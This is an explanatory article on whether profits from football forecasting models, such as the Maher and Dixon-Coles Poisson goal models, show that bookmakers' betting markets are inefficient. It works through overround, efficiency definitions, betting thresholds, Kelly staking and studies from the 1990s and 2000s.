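# Do betting profits from football forecasting models show that the betting market is inefficient?

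## Bookmakers' odds and what an efficient betting market would mean

In most countries, people bet on football matches with a bookmaker, a firm that publishes a price for each possible result and pays out on the winning bets. Since 1997 a number of researchers have tried to beat those prices with statistics. They estimate how likely each result is, most of them using the Poisson distribution (a formula for the probability of a given number of events, such as goals). They then pick the bets on which the bookmaker seems to pay too much and add up what those bets would have earned, and many report a profit.

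Economists care about profits from football forecasting models because they have argued for decades over whether competitive markets get prices right. If anyone can make money from a formula and a list of old scores, the bookmakers' prices look wrong. But judging this requires a definition of "wrong" and an explanation of how a bookmaker's price relates to a probability.

### Odds, overround and implied probability

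Most of the studies deal with the match-result market (1X2), which covers bets on a home win, a draw or an away win. Bookmakers in continental Europe quote decimal odds, the amount they pay back, including the stake, for each unit staked on a winning bet. At odds of 2.10 on the home team, a bettor who stakes 1 gets back 2.10 if that team wins, a profit of 1.10, and otherwise loses the stake. British and Irish bookmakers often quote only the profit, as a fraction, so 13/8 means a profit of 13 on a stake of 8, or 2.625 in decimal odds.

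These are fixed odds. The bookmaker may change them at any time, but not for bets already placed (Whelan, 2026, *The Book Balancing Myth*). At many racetracks, the operator instead pools all the stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners, so nobody knows the payout until betting closes. With fixed odds, a researcher who has a record of the odds knows exactly what a winning bet would have paid.

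Take a match with odds of 2.10 on the home win, 3.40 on the draw and 3.60 on the away win. If a bet wins with probability p at decimal odds D, the average payout per unit staked is p × D, so the bettor breaks even on average when p equals 1/D. The break-even probabilities for the three bets are 47.6%, 29.4% and 27.8%, which add up to 104.8%. Exactly one of the three results must happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%. The extra 4.8% is the overround, the bookmaker's built-in margin. Some writers, including Whelan (2026) in *Basics of Betting Markets*, use "overround" for the whole sum, 1.048.

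Dividing each inverse by 1.048 removes the excess and gives the implied probabilities: 45.4% for the home win, 28.1% for the draw and 26.5% for the away win. If those are the true probabilities, each of the three bets pays back 1/1.048, or 0.954, per unit on average, and the bettor loses about 4.6%. The loss is always a little smaller than the overround, and the gap widens as the margin grows: an overround of 10% means a loss of 9.1%. Margins vary a good deal between matches and firms. Whelan's worked example is Tottenham against Aston Villa on 10 January 2026, for which the bookmaker Paddy Power offered 2.625, 3.40 and 2.50. The overround there was 7.5% and the expected loss 7%. (Villa, the narrow favourite, won 2–1.)

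Dividing by the sum is a convention that gives the right answer only under a condition set out by Hegarty and Whelan (2024) in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*. If the bookmaker judges the probabilities correctly and sets the odds so that every bet on a match has the same expected payout, m, then p × D = m for each result, so p = m/D. Since the probabilities must add up to one, m is one divided by the sum of the inverse odds, which gives the proportional rescaling just described. If the expected payouts differ between results, the rescaled figures are inaccurate.

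In practice, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average than bets on likely ones. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, treat this favourite-longshot bias as well known. Because of it, proportional rescaling makes outsiders look somewhat likelier to win than they are. The convention fails altogether for extreme favourites, as the analysts at Data Golf, a golf statistics site, point out. At the same expected payout of 0.954, a team with a 98% chance of winning would have odds of 0.97, so a winning bettor would get back less than the stake.

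Another way to remove the margin is to subtract the same amount from each of the inverse odds, which in the example gives 46.0%, 27.8% and 26.2%. A third method, named after the economist Hyun Song Shin, treats part of the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information, though Whelan (2024) objects that it tends to detect insiders where there are none. For a match between fairly equal teams, the choice of method changes the probabilities by about half a percentage point. This can matter because a betting strategy may rely on gaps of only a few points between the model's probabilities and those implied by the odds.

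The 4.6% figure needs qualifying for the same reason. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, applied the overround formula to the average odds on 84,230 European matches from 2011 to 2022. The formula predicted a loss of 6.5%, but equal stakes on every available bet would have lost 7.8%.

### What economists mean by an efficient market

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), the survey that gave market efficiency its standard form in finance, calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Fama added that this definition is too general to test. To test it, a researcher must first specify the return a correctly priced asset should earn. In an efficient market, no trading system that uses only the available information has an expected profit above that return.

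The hypothesis becomes more demanding as it covers more information, and Fama sorted tests of it into three forms. Weak-form tests check whether anyone can profit from past prices. Semi-strong tests check the same for all obviously public information, which for companies includes earnings reports and share issues. Strong-form tests check whether some people profit from information that only they hold.

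Gross and Rebeggiani (2018), in *Chance or Ability?*, applied the weak and semi-strong forms of market efficiency to football. Under the weak form, a bettor who knows only the history of the odds should do no better than the bookmaker's margin allows. Under the semi-strong form, public information such as past results should neither improve on the forecasts contained in the odds nor earn a better return. They left out the strong form because clubs play in front of large crowds and the press discusses every player's condition, although they noted that evidence of match-fixing is a reason for caution. A goals model fitted to past scores uses public information, so its profits are relevant to the semi-strong form.

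Fama held that trading costs, even large ones, do not in themselves make a market inefficient, because prices may still reflect all available information when people do trade. He also held that disagreement among investors does not imply inefficiency unless some of them can "consistently make better evaluations of available information than are implicit in market prices", an ability that a successful football modeller would need.

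In 1978, the economist Michael Jensen gave a more practical definition, under which a market is efficient with respect to a set of information if nobody can make economic profits, meaning profits after costs, by trading on it. *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama, 1991) gives a similar definition, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the marginal gain from acting on it no longer exceeds the marginal cost. Fama considered this version more economically sensible and the costless version "surely false", but he kept the costless version as a benchmark because it avoids having to decide what counts as a reasonable cost.

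Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) also argued, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that the costless version could not hold even in principle. If prices already contained all information, they reasoned, people who spend money gathering it would earn nothing for it and would stop. Prices can therefore reflect only part of what these people know. Someone who beats football odds has to collect data on thousands of matches, maintain a model and keep accounts with several bookmakers. If this work earns a return of 1% on stakes, Jensen's definition gives little reason to call the market inefficient.

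### Losing less and winning

A correctly priced share normally earns a positive return, whereas a correctly priced bet with a bookmaker loses money on average because of the bookmaker's margin. A betting strategy can therefore do better than normal and still lose money, and the literature has separate standards for above-normal returns and for profit.

Under statistical efficiency, no group of bets has a predictably better expected return than another. Economic efficiency requires only that no strategy based on available information has a positive expected return after all costs. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) illustrates the difference with American point-spread betting, where the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start so that each side of the bet wins about half the time. The market is statistically efficient if no rule picks winners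 at a rate different from 50%, but because a bettor stakes 11 to win 10, a rule makes money only if it wins more than 52.4% of the time. A rule that wins 51.5% of the time, over enough bets to rule out luck, is therefore evidence of statistical inefficiency even though it loses money.

The football odds from the example work the same way. In the table, the odds stay at 2.10, 3.40 and 3.60 while the true chances vary.

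| True chance of home win, draw, away win | Expected return on home bet | On draw | On away bet | Statistically efficient? | Economically efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.4%, 28.1%, 26.5% | −4.6% | −4.6% | −4.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 47%, 28%, 25% | −1.3% | −4.8% | −10.0% | No | Yes |
| 49%, 27.5%, 23.5% | +2.9% | −6.5% | −15.4% | No | No, if costs stay below 2.9% |

In the middle row, the bookmaker has underrated the home team. A bettor who knows this can cut the expected loss from 4.6% to 1.3% but cannot profit, because the home bet becomes profitable only when the true chance of a home win exceeds 47.6%, more than two points above the implied 45.4%. The margin therefore protects the bookmaker from errors of that size. Even in the last row, a cost outside the odds, such as the tax on stakes that Germany introduced in 2012, could turn the gain into a loss. The middle row resembles the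 findings of Hegarty and Whelan's 2024 paper on the same 84,230 matches, in which returns differed between bets but almost none were positive.

The answer can also depend on whose odds the researcher uses. If a second bookmaker offers 2.20 on the home win, the break-even probability drops to 45.5%, almost the same as the probability implied by the first bookmaker's odds. A bettor with no insight would then lose almost nothing on average on that bet. Studies therefore have to state whether they assume average odds (the mean across several bookmakers) or best odds (the highest that any of them offers).

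In *Anomalies*, Thaler and Ziemba (1988) call a betting market "weakly" efficient if no bet has a positive expected value and "strongly" efficient if all bets have the same expected return. These terms correspond roughly to economic and statistical efficiency, respectively. They are easy to confuse with Fama's weak and strong forms, which are unrelated and differ in the information that the bettor has.

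### Why test efficiency on bets

Shares are poorly suited to testing market efficiency because of what Fama called the joint-hypothesis problem. If one kind of share earns more than the rest for twenty years, investors may have priced it too low, or it may carry more risk, so people demanded a higher return for holding it. To decide, a researcher needs a theory of how much return a given risk deserves. If returns don't match the theory, the market may be inefficient or the theory may be wrong. Fama therefore expected that precise conclusions about the degree of efficiency would probably remain impossible.

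A bet also differs from a share in having a definite end point at which its value becomes certain, as Thaler and Ziemba stressed. A share's value today depends on future dividends and on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow. After the final whistle, the home bet in the example is worth either 2.10 or nothing, however optimistic bettors were. A researcher can therefore compare the price directly with the value, which is how Tetlock measured pricing errors on TradeSports.com, an online exchange for one-day bets on events.

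In standard theory, investors require extra return on assets that lose value when most other assets do, because they cannot avoid that loss by diversifying. Football bets do not carry this kind of risk, since results do not follow the economy and somebody who places thousands of small bets on different matches can average most of the risk away. If bets chosen by a fixed rule keep making money, compensation for risk is therefore an unconvincing explanation, although it would be the main defence of market efficiency if a similar rule made money on shares.

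Vandenbruaene and colleagues add that a bet lasts days or hours, so interest hardly matters, and that much less information is relevant to a match than to a multinational company. The short life of a bet should also help bettors learn. In *Parimutuel betting markets*, Ziemba (2020) repeats his 1988 argument with Thaler that quick, repeated feedback gives betting markets a better chance of being efficient than other markets. These favourable conditions make evidence of inefficiency more informative, but they also make it risky to infer from an efficient betting market that the stock market is efficient. The risk is greater because online bookmakers can limit a customer's stakes or close the account, a power that share sellers do not have over buyers.

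A single match result cannot show whether 45.4% was the right probability. That takes a long run of bets, and even then the returns are noisy. Whelan's lecture notes give the variance of the payout on a one-unit bet as D² × p × (1 − p). For the home bet at 2.10, the standard deviation is therefore about 1.05 units, more than twenty times the expected loss of 0.046. Over 1,000 such bets on different matches, a bettor with no skill should lose 46 units on average, with a standard deviation of 33. Roughly one such bettor in twelve would finish ahead.

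A profit reported in a published study could have several explanations. Suppose a researcher fits a model to old scores, tests it against several seasons of recorded odds, and finds that the bets it selects would have made a 5% return on stakes (net profit divided by the total staked). The bookmakers may have mispriced those matches. The researcher may have been lucky, or may have tried many betting rules and published the profitable one. The model may also forecast football less accurately than the odds do overall and still make a profit on the few bets it selects. Finally, the profit may have been unobtainable in practice, because no bookmaker would have kept offering those prices to a customer who kept winning.

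## How a model of goals is turned into bets

Most of the betting studies start from a model that Michael Maher published in 1982. The model forecasts the number of goals each side will score, and the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win follow from those forecasts. Researchers can also forecast the three results directly. Studies comparing the two approaches have reached different conclusions about which is more accurate (Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni, 2021, *On the dependence in football match outcomes*). A goals model has the practical advantage that its score probabilities also cover other bets, such as whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals.

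### Maher's model

The Poisson distribution needs only one number, the mean. If a team scores λ goals on average in a certain kind of match, the probability that it scores exactly k goals is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! equals 1). A team with a mean of 1.6 goals fails to score in 20.2% of such matches, scores once in 32.3%, twice in 25.8% and three times in 13.8%. The formula is exact if goals come at a constant rate throughout the match and one goal does not affect the chance of another.

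In Maher's model the mean depends on who is playing and where. Each team has an attack strength and a defence strength, and all teams share one home advantage. Langseth, in *Beating the bookie*, writes the two means as products:

- home side's mean, λ = home advantage × home side's attack × away side's defence
- away side's mean, μ = away side's attack × home side's defence

A lower defence figure is better because it lowers the opponent's mean number of goals. Attack strengths average one, so an average attack playing away would average 1.2 goals against a defence of 1.2. If home advantage raises scoring by a third, the same attack would average 1.6 goals against that defence at home. If the visitors also have an average attack and the home side's defence is 1.1, the away mean is 1.1 goals.

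Researchers estimate the strengths from past scores by maximum likelihood. For any set of strengths, the model gives a probability for each score that occurred, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all matches. No formula gives the strengths that maximise the likelihood, so a computer searches for them step by step. The researcher also has to fix the average attack, because doubling every attack and halving every defence would leave all the means unchanged.

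Many papers use the logarithms of the strengths, which add instead of multiplying. On that scale, a difference of 0.1 changes a team's mean goals by about 10%. Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale (2016), in *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores*, fitted a close relative of Maher's model to four and a half seasons of the Premier League, England's top division, ending in 2016. They estimated a home advantage of 0.29, or 34% more goals. Manchester City's attack strength was 0.55 and Burnley's was −0.47, so City would score at 2.8 times Burnley's rate against the same defence. Even for clubs that played in the league throughout, the attack strengths had standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10, so a typical error in one strength changes a team's mean by 7% to 10%.

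Maher's main version treats the two sides' goals as independent, so the probability of a score is the product of two Poisson probabilities. In a match with λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1, the home side scores exactly once with probability 32.3% and the away side fails to score with probability 33.3%, so the probability of a 1–0 result is 10.8%. Adding up the probabilities of every score in which the home side has more goals gives a 49.0% chance of a home win. The same method gives 24.9% for the draw and 26.2% for the away win.

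Suppose the bookmaker offers the earlier example's odds of 2.10, 3.40 and 3.60. Multiplying the model's probability for each outcome by its decimal odds gives the value ratio, the average payout per unit staked if the model is right.

| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 49.0% | 24.9% | 26.2% |
| Implied probability | 45.4% | 28.1% | 26.5% |
| Decimal odds | 2.10 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
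| Value ratio | 1.028 | 0.846 | 0.941 |

Only the home win has a value ratio above one, so a bettor who trusts the model backs the home team and expects to earn 2.8% on the stake. The model's probability is 3.5 percentage points above the implied one, but 2.2 of those points only cover the bookmaker's margin.

### The two additions of Dixon and Coles

In *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market* (1997), Dixon and Coles fitted a modified version of Maher's model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995. Bets chosen with the model in the following season made a profit. Petretta and colleagues say the Dixon and Coles model is still a point of reference in the betting industry.

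One of the modifications corrects the probability of draws, which Maher's independent version tends to underestimate. Dixon and Coles multiply the probabilities of the four lowest scores by factors that depend on the two means and a new parameter, ρ. The table applies these factors to the worked match with ρ = −0.1.

| Score | Factor | Independent Poisson | Factor at ρ = −0.1 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
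| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 6.7% | 1.176 | 7.9% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 7.4% | 0.840 | 6.2% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 10.8% | 0.890 | 9.6% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 11.8% | 1.100 | 13.0% |

If ρ is zero, all four factors equal one and the model is the same as Maher's. If ρ is negative, 0–0 and 1–1 become likelier and 1–0 and 0–1 less likely. All four probabilities change by the same amount, |ρ|λμe^(−λ−μ), which is 1.2 percentage points here. The total therefore stays at 100%, and each side's own goals still follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean. In this match, ρ must lie between −0.625 and 0.568, because outside that range a probability would be negative.

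The correction moves 1.2 percentage points from the home win and 1.2 from the away win to the draw. The home probability falls from 49.0% to 47.8%, although the strengths of the two teams have not changed. This lowers the value ratio of the home bet from 1.028 to 1.003 and its expected profit from 2.8% to 0.3%. The draw probability rises to 27.3%, which is still too low to justify a bet at odds of 3.40.

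Getting ρ right is therefore worth money, but estimates of it vary. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) gives −0.060, which would make the home win probability 48.2% and the value ratio 1.013 in the worked match. Petretta and colleagues found a correlation of −0.085 between home and away goals, too large to be chance, in 9,130 matches from the five biggest European leagues between 2014 and 2019. They also found departures from independence well outside the four lowest scores, with home teams losing 0–4 about 40% more often than independence would predict and 4–4 draws occurring about half as often as predicted. Some of this must come from pooling matches, since strong teams playing weak ones produce lopsided scores even if goals within each match are independent. Petretta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the dependence for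 a given pair of teams directly, because the pair meets at each ground only once a season.

The other modification gives recent matches more weight. Clubs buy players and sack managers, so a result from three years ago is a poor guide to a team's present strength. Dixon and Coles weight each past match by exp(−ξt) in the likelihood, where t is the match's age in half-weeks, and re-estimate the strengths at each new date. With their value of ξ, 0.0065, a match played a year ago counts about half as much as one played yesterday.

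Dixon and Coles chose ξ by comparing forecasts. Maximising the weighted likelihood cannot determine ξ, because discounting the past more heavily always makes that likelihood larger. For each of a range of values, they forecast every match from earlier matches only and added up the logarithms of the probabilities given to the results that occurred (home win, draw or away win). They kept the value with the highest total.

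Boshnakov and colleagues used the same method but also counted forecasts of whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. The best forgetting rate they found was 0.002, at which a match takes more than three years to lose half its weight. Their total changed by only about one unit in 315 between rates of zero and 0.008, so the evidence for any particular rate was weak. Altmann's 2004 thesis, *A statistical approach to sports betting*, notes that the weighting also discounts old evidence about home advantage. Home advantage hardly changes, so its estimate can swing too much with recent results.

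### Later variants

Karlis and Ntzoufras (2003) used a bivariate Poisson distribution, in which the two scores share a random component, and added extra probability to draws. Rue and Salvesen (2000) let each team's strengths drift at random, so uncertainty about a team grows with the time since its last match. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) drops the common assumption that attack and defence change at the same constant pace. *Extending the Dixon and Coles model* (2023) shows that the low-score correction belongs to a larger family of distributions, so a researcher can keep the correction and replace the Poisson part. Petretta and colleagues make one side's expected goals depend on how many the other has scored.

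Boshnakov and colleagues replaced the Poisson distribution with a Weibull count model, in which the chance of a goal can rise or fall with the time since the previous one, and reported positive returns from betting with it. They linked the two teams' scores with a copula, a function that joins two distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. In their comparison of four models, the independent Poisson model scored 6,650 on the Akaike information criterion and the full model scored 6,628. The criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. Allowing for dependence accounted for 12 to 16 points of the improvement and the Weibull distribution for 6 to 10. The Weibull shape parameter, which equals one when goals follow a Poisson distribution, was estimated at 1.05 for home teams and 0.98 for away teams. Both are within about one standard error of one, so the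 Poisson distribution is a good approximation once the model allows for the teams' strengths.

### When to bet

In the worked match, a small error in the estimated home mean is enough to make the home bet unprofitable. The expected profit would be zero if the true home mean were 1.55 instead of 1.60. Overestimating the home side's attack by 8%, an ordinary error given the standard errors above, would mean that the true mean was about 1.48 and the probability of a home win was 45.8%. The bet would then have an expected loss of 3.8%.

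Bettors therefore usually ask for a safety margin and bet only when the gap between model and odds passes a threshold. Dixon and Coles set a minimum for the expected gain per unit staked, which is the value ratio minus one. Other researchers set a minimum difference between the model's probability and the implied probability. These rules pick different bets. Suppose the model's probability is two points above the implied one and the overround is 4.8%, as in the example. On an outsider with an implied probability of 10%, the value ratio is 1.145. On a favourite with an implied probability of 60%, it is 0.986 and the bet loses money. A value-ratio rule therefore favours outsiders, on which small errors in probability look like large profits. Langseth mentions Blackburn's visit to Manchester United in 2011–12, when the odds on Blackburn were 25. All the models gave them less than a 10% chance,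 but anything above 4% would have made the bet look profitable. (Blackburn won.)

Raising the threshold always raises the expected return calculated from the model, because it removes the bets with the smallest expected profits. The effect on the actual return depends on why the model's probabilities differ from those implied by the odds. As an example, suppose the home odds are 2.10 in a large number of matches and the implied probability, 45.4%, is exactly right. The model's home probability is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of four percentage points. This is not a large error, because each forecast uses four estimated strengths, and a typical error in one of them can move the home probability by three points.

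| Minimum value ratio | Share of matches bet on | Expected return according to the model | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29% | +5.3% | −4.6% |
| 1.05 | 13% | +9.2% | −4.6% |
| 1.10 | 4% | +13.4% | −4.6% |
| 1.15 | 1% | +17.8% | −4.6% |

Every bet in this example is a mistake, and a stricter threshold only picks out the bigger ones. It also leaves so few bets that a bettor may need many seasons to discover the problem.

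Bets do better if the model contains information that the odds do not reflect. Suppose the true probability lies halfway between the model's figure and the implied one. A bet with a value ratio of 1.10 then earns 2.7% on average, rather than the 10% the model predicts. The home bet in the worked match, at 1.028, loses 0.9% on average. Bets make money only above a value ratio of about 1.046, so a threshold set at that level would exclude the losing ones.

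Some disagreements between the model and the odds come from the bookmaker's errors and others from the model's, and the largest are the most suspect. A model that uses only past scores has no information about an injured striker or a manager who rests his best players before a cup final, but the bookmaker may. When such news breaks, the odds on the weakened team lengthen, the model's probability stays the same, and the value ratio rises. If the ratio passes the threshold, the bet qualifies only because the model lacks the news.

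Milliner, White and Webber (2009), in *A Statistical Development of Fixed Odds Betting Rules in Soccer*, tested a betting threshold on new matches. They first forecast away wins in 194 English and Scottish league matches from October 2007, using a newspaper's team ratings instead of a goals model, and compared the forecasts with the odds of the bookmaker Ladbrokes. Betting would have been most profitable when the ratio of forecast to implied probability was above 1.596. With the overround of about 10% that was usual in Britain at the time, this corresponds to a value ratio of about 1.45. The rule selected 29 bets, which returned 67% on stakes. On 63 new matches in January 2008, it selected 13 bets and roughly broke even. Thirteen bets are too few to prove that the rule had stopped working, but the 67% return was bound to overstate how well it worked, because they chose the threshold that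 gave the highest profit on the October matches.

Milliner and colleagues also tried a rule that runs against the usual advice. They predicted the bookmaker's price from the ratings and from how long each team had recently spent in the lead, and bet only when the actual price was close to the prediction. This earned 35% on the original matches and 20% on the new ones, again from a handful of bets. They concluded that a bettor should avoid matches with large discrepancies, which makes sense if those are the matches where a model has missed something.

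### How much to bet

A bettor using equal stakes puts the same amount on every bet that passes the threshold. This makes results easy to read, because the return on stakes is the average of the returns on the individual bets, but the method does not account for risk. Langseth compares an away win with a probability of 30% at odds of 3.60 and a home win with a probability of 90% at odds of 1.20. Both have a value ratio of 1.08, so a bettor using equal stakes treats them alike, although the first bet loses seven times in ten and the second once in ten.

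In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed staking the fraction of one's money, f, that maximises its average growth rate. With probability p and decimal odds D, this growth rate is

p × ln(1 + f(D − 1)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

and the fraction that makes it largest is

f = (pD − 1) / (D − 1)

The Kelly stake f, as a share of the bettor's money, is the expected profit per unit staked divided by the net odds. For the home bet in the worked match, f is 0.028 divided by 1.10, so the stake is 2.6%. For Langseth's two bets, the stakes are 3.1% on the away win and 40% on the home win.

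Rue and Salvesen chose a more cautious rule. As Altmann's thesis explains, they maximised the expected profit minus its variance. The resulting stake is the expected profit per unit staked divided by twice the variance of that profit, or zero if the expected profit is negative. For the home bet, the variance is about 1.10, so the stake is 1.3% of the bettor's money. When the expected profit is small, this stake is about half the Kelly stake, which is then close to the expected profit divided by the variance.

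| ρ | Home probability | Value ratio | Kelly stake | Variance-adjusted stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 1.028 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| −0.06 | 48.2% | 1.013 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| −0.10 | 47.8% | 1.003 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A bettor using equal stakes would bet the same amount on the home team in all three rows. The other two rules reduce the stake as the expected profit disappears, but they depend heavily on accurate probabilities, particularly at short odds. For example, if the true probability of Langseth's home win were 89% instead of 90%, the correct Kelly stake would be 34%.

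A bettor who stakes too much can lose money in the long run even when every bet has a positive expected profit. Suppose the true home probability in the worked match is 47.8%, but the bettor uses Maher's model without the correction and stakes 2.6% of their money, more than eight times the correct size. Each bet is still profitable on average, but a typical bettor would lose about a quarter of the starting money over 1,000 such bets. Many bettors therefore use half the Kelly stake, which gives up only about a quarter of the growth if the probabilities are right.

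Kelly's formula assumes a bet that either wins or loses, but in the match-result market a bettor can back more than one of the three results. Whelan's paper *On Optimal Betting Strategies With Multiple Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2025) shows that the best strategy can then include a bet with a negative expected return, because it pays out when the others lose. In the worked match, the away bet would be worth adding to the home bet only if its value ratio were at least 0.974. Its ratio is 0.941, so the bettor backs only the home win.

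*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) argues that formal rules of this kind beat flat stakes, and that a worse model can easily outperform a better one if its staking strategy is better. A reported profit therefore reflects the forecasts, the threshold and the stakes together. Langseth's results suggest that luck may matter more than any of these over a short period. Langseth simulated bets at William Hill's odds in the second half of two Premier League seasons, using three models and four staking rules. In 2011–12 all twelve combinations made money, between 12% and 24% of the amount staked. In 2012–13 eleven of them lost money. Changing the staking rule moved a model's return by at most 11 percentage points within a season, whereas changing the season moved it by 14 to 51 points.

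Langseth also tried putting each round's entire stake on the one bet with the highest expected return, which amounts to an extremely high threshold. With one model this earned 62% in 2011–12, mostly because Liverpool lost at home to West Bromwich Albion and to Wigan. Without those two matches the strategy would have made a considerable loss.

Staking rules also affect how researchers report a profit. Langseth reports it as a percentage of the total staked, while Rue and Salvesen report it as a percentage of the starting capital. A bettor who stakes ten times the starting capital over a season and earns 3% on those stakes ends the season with 30% more capital, so the two kinds of figure can't be compared without knowing the total staked relative to the starting capital.

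## The case that the odds were wrong: studies of the 1990s and early 2000s

Dixon and Coles reported a profit from betting with a goals model that uses only past scores, even though the bookmaker's margin takes about a tenth of the average bettor's stakes. Vlastakis, Dotsis and Markellos, in *Beating the Odds*, argue that the odds therefore cannot have reflected all the information in past results about the two teams, and conclude that the market was not efficient in the semi-strong form. Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Profiting from arbitrage and odds biases of the European football gambling market*, also cite the study as evidence of inefficiency, along with later ones by Rue and Salvesen and by Dixon and Pope.

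Odds compilers, who set a bookmaker's prices, could plausibly have overlooked useful information. According to Altmann's thesis, *A statistical approach to sports betting*, most odds in 2004 still came from the compilers' experience and a few simple averages, or from how customers were betting. The thesis also cites a study by Forrest and Simmons, which found that professional newspaper tipsters forecasting English and Scottish matches gave too much weight to some public information and neglected other information that predicted results well.

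A bookmaker may also misprice a match on purpose. Kuypers (2000), as summarised by Vlastakis and colleagues, found that a profit-maximising bookmaker can set inefficient odds when customers misjudge the teams. The market passed an efficiency test that used the odds alone, but a strategy that combined the odds with other public information had a positive expected return.

Bettors could profit only if the mispricing was large. Constantinou and Fenton report that five bookmakers had overrounds of 10% to 12% on English matches between 1998 and 2003, and those of William Hill and Ladbrokes were still above 12% in the Premier League in 2005–06. At an overround of 12%, a bettor who picks at random loses 10.7% of the stake on average. The table shows how high the model's probability must be for a bet to reach a given value ratio at that overround.

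| Implied probability | Value ratio of 1.00 | Value ratio of 1.05 | Value ratio of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| 45% | 50.4% | 52.9% | 58.0% |
| 60% | 67.2% | 70.6% | 77.3% |

### The test by Dixon and Coles

Dixon was already testing a betting program before his article with Coles appeared. Times Higher Education's *Scoring against the bookies* (1995) described a program by Dixon, then a research associate at Lancaster University, and Michael Robinson, a postgraduate student. The program used three years of English professional football results. Over the first 30 weeks, its bets would have returned 10% if they had had the money and confidence to place them all. Dixon expected random bets to lose about 25%. That is more than twice the loss implied by a 12% overround, so it may also allow for betting tax.

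Dixon admitted being tempted at first to disbelieve the program because its suggestions seemed so unlikely. In Dixon's example, it gave Preston a 20% chance of beating Blackpool when the decimal odds were 10.00, a value ratio of 2.0. The report does not give the number of bets behind the 10%, so it is hard to judge how much of it was luck.

For the published test, Dixon and Coles simulated bets at bookmakers' odds from 1995–96. They bet whenever the expected gain (the value ratio minus one) exceeded a threshold, and tried a range of thresholds. Altmann, whose thesis Dixon supervised, reports that the strategy made an overall profit when the threshold was above 0.15, the level in the last column of the table.

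Very few bets passed such a strict test. According to Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2013), in *Profiting from an inefficient association football gambling market*, some of the profitable returns came from as few as ten bets. At lower thresholds, which allowed more bets, the model lost money. A profit over ten bets could easily be luck. At odds of 4.00, a bettor picking at random would finish ahead after ten bets about four times in ten.

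Dixon and Coles measured this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new sets of bets at random from the original bets, so that some bets appear several times in a set and others not at all. The spread of returns across these sets gives an interval for the true return. According to Altmann's thesis, the 90% intervals above the 0.15 threshold generally included zero, so the strategy might only have broken even. They generally also included the loss that random betting would have made, so the test could not rule out that the model contained no useful information beyond what was in the odds.

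The change in returns with the threshold is somewhat better evidence. If the model had no such information, its bets would lose about the same at every threshold, as in the earlier example where every bet was a mistake. Instead, the returns went from a loss at low thresholds to a profit at high ones, as they should if the largest disagreements between model and odds were partly the bookmaker's mistakes. But the strictest thresholds also left the fewest bets, so one or two lucky wins could have produced the same pattern. Profits at several thresholds are also not independent evidence, because every bet that passes a threshold of 0.20 also passes one of 0.15. Altmann concluded that there was "some indication" that a fairly simple model could support profitable betting, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

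### Larger profits at one bookmaker

Rue and Salvesen (2000) reported much larger profits. They tested their model, in which each team's strengths change over time, against the odds of the Antigua-based bookmaker Intertops. According to Constantinou and colleagues, the model won 15 of its 48 bets on the Premier League, for a profit of 39.6%. In Division 1, then the second tier of English football, it won 27 of 64 bets, for a profit of 54%. Altmann's thesis describes a 1997 version of the study, in which simulated betting on the Premier League returned 47% of the original capital in 1995–96 and 22% in 1996–97.

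All four results are profits, which makes a stronger case than a profit in a single season would. They are percentages of the starting capital, which can differ greatly from returns on stakes, but the two were probably close here because Rue and Salvesen's rule usually stakes a few per cent of the capital on each bet. The 48 bets would then add up to roughly the starting capital, and the return on stakes would also be near 40%.

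A return that high is difficult to explain by skill alone. With an overround of 12%, a bet on a result with an implied probability of 25% earns 40% on average only if the result happens 39% of the time. The odds might be that wrong for a few of the selected bets, but probably not on average over a whole season. Luck probably accounts for a good part of the profit, even if the model also had some real advantage.

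All the bets were also with the same firm. Constantinou and Fenton argue that no single bookmaker can represent the whole market, because margins on the same league differ so much. In 2005–06, for example, the average overround on Premier League matches was 7.9% at bet365 and 12.5% at William Hill. If Intertops was slow to correct its odds in the late 1990s, the results show a weakness at Intertops, and other bookmakers may have had the right odds. However, a bettor needs only one bookmaker to be wrong, and one bookmaker's errors would also be enough to violate economic efficiency, provided that the firm accepted the bets.

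The higher profit in Division 1 would make sense if compilers knew less about smaller clubs. Vlastakis and colleagues say compilers' expertise is often hazy in the lower divisions, and Constantinou and Fenton infer from later data that bookmakers' odds differ more from one another there. But Rue and Salvesen thought it natural for bookmakers to offer better odds on the Premier League, where most people bet, and a larger margin in Division 1 would make it harder for a model to profit there. With 48 bets in one division and 64 in the other, the difference between 39.6% and 54% could easily be due to chance.

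### Several bookmakers and exact scores

*The value of statistical forecasts in the UK association football betting market* (Dixon and Pope, 2004) compared forecasts from a goals model with several bookmakers' odds on match results and exact scores from 1993 to 1996. It concluded that the market was inefficient.

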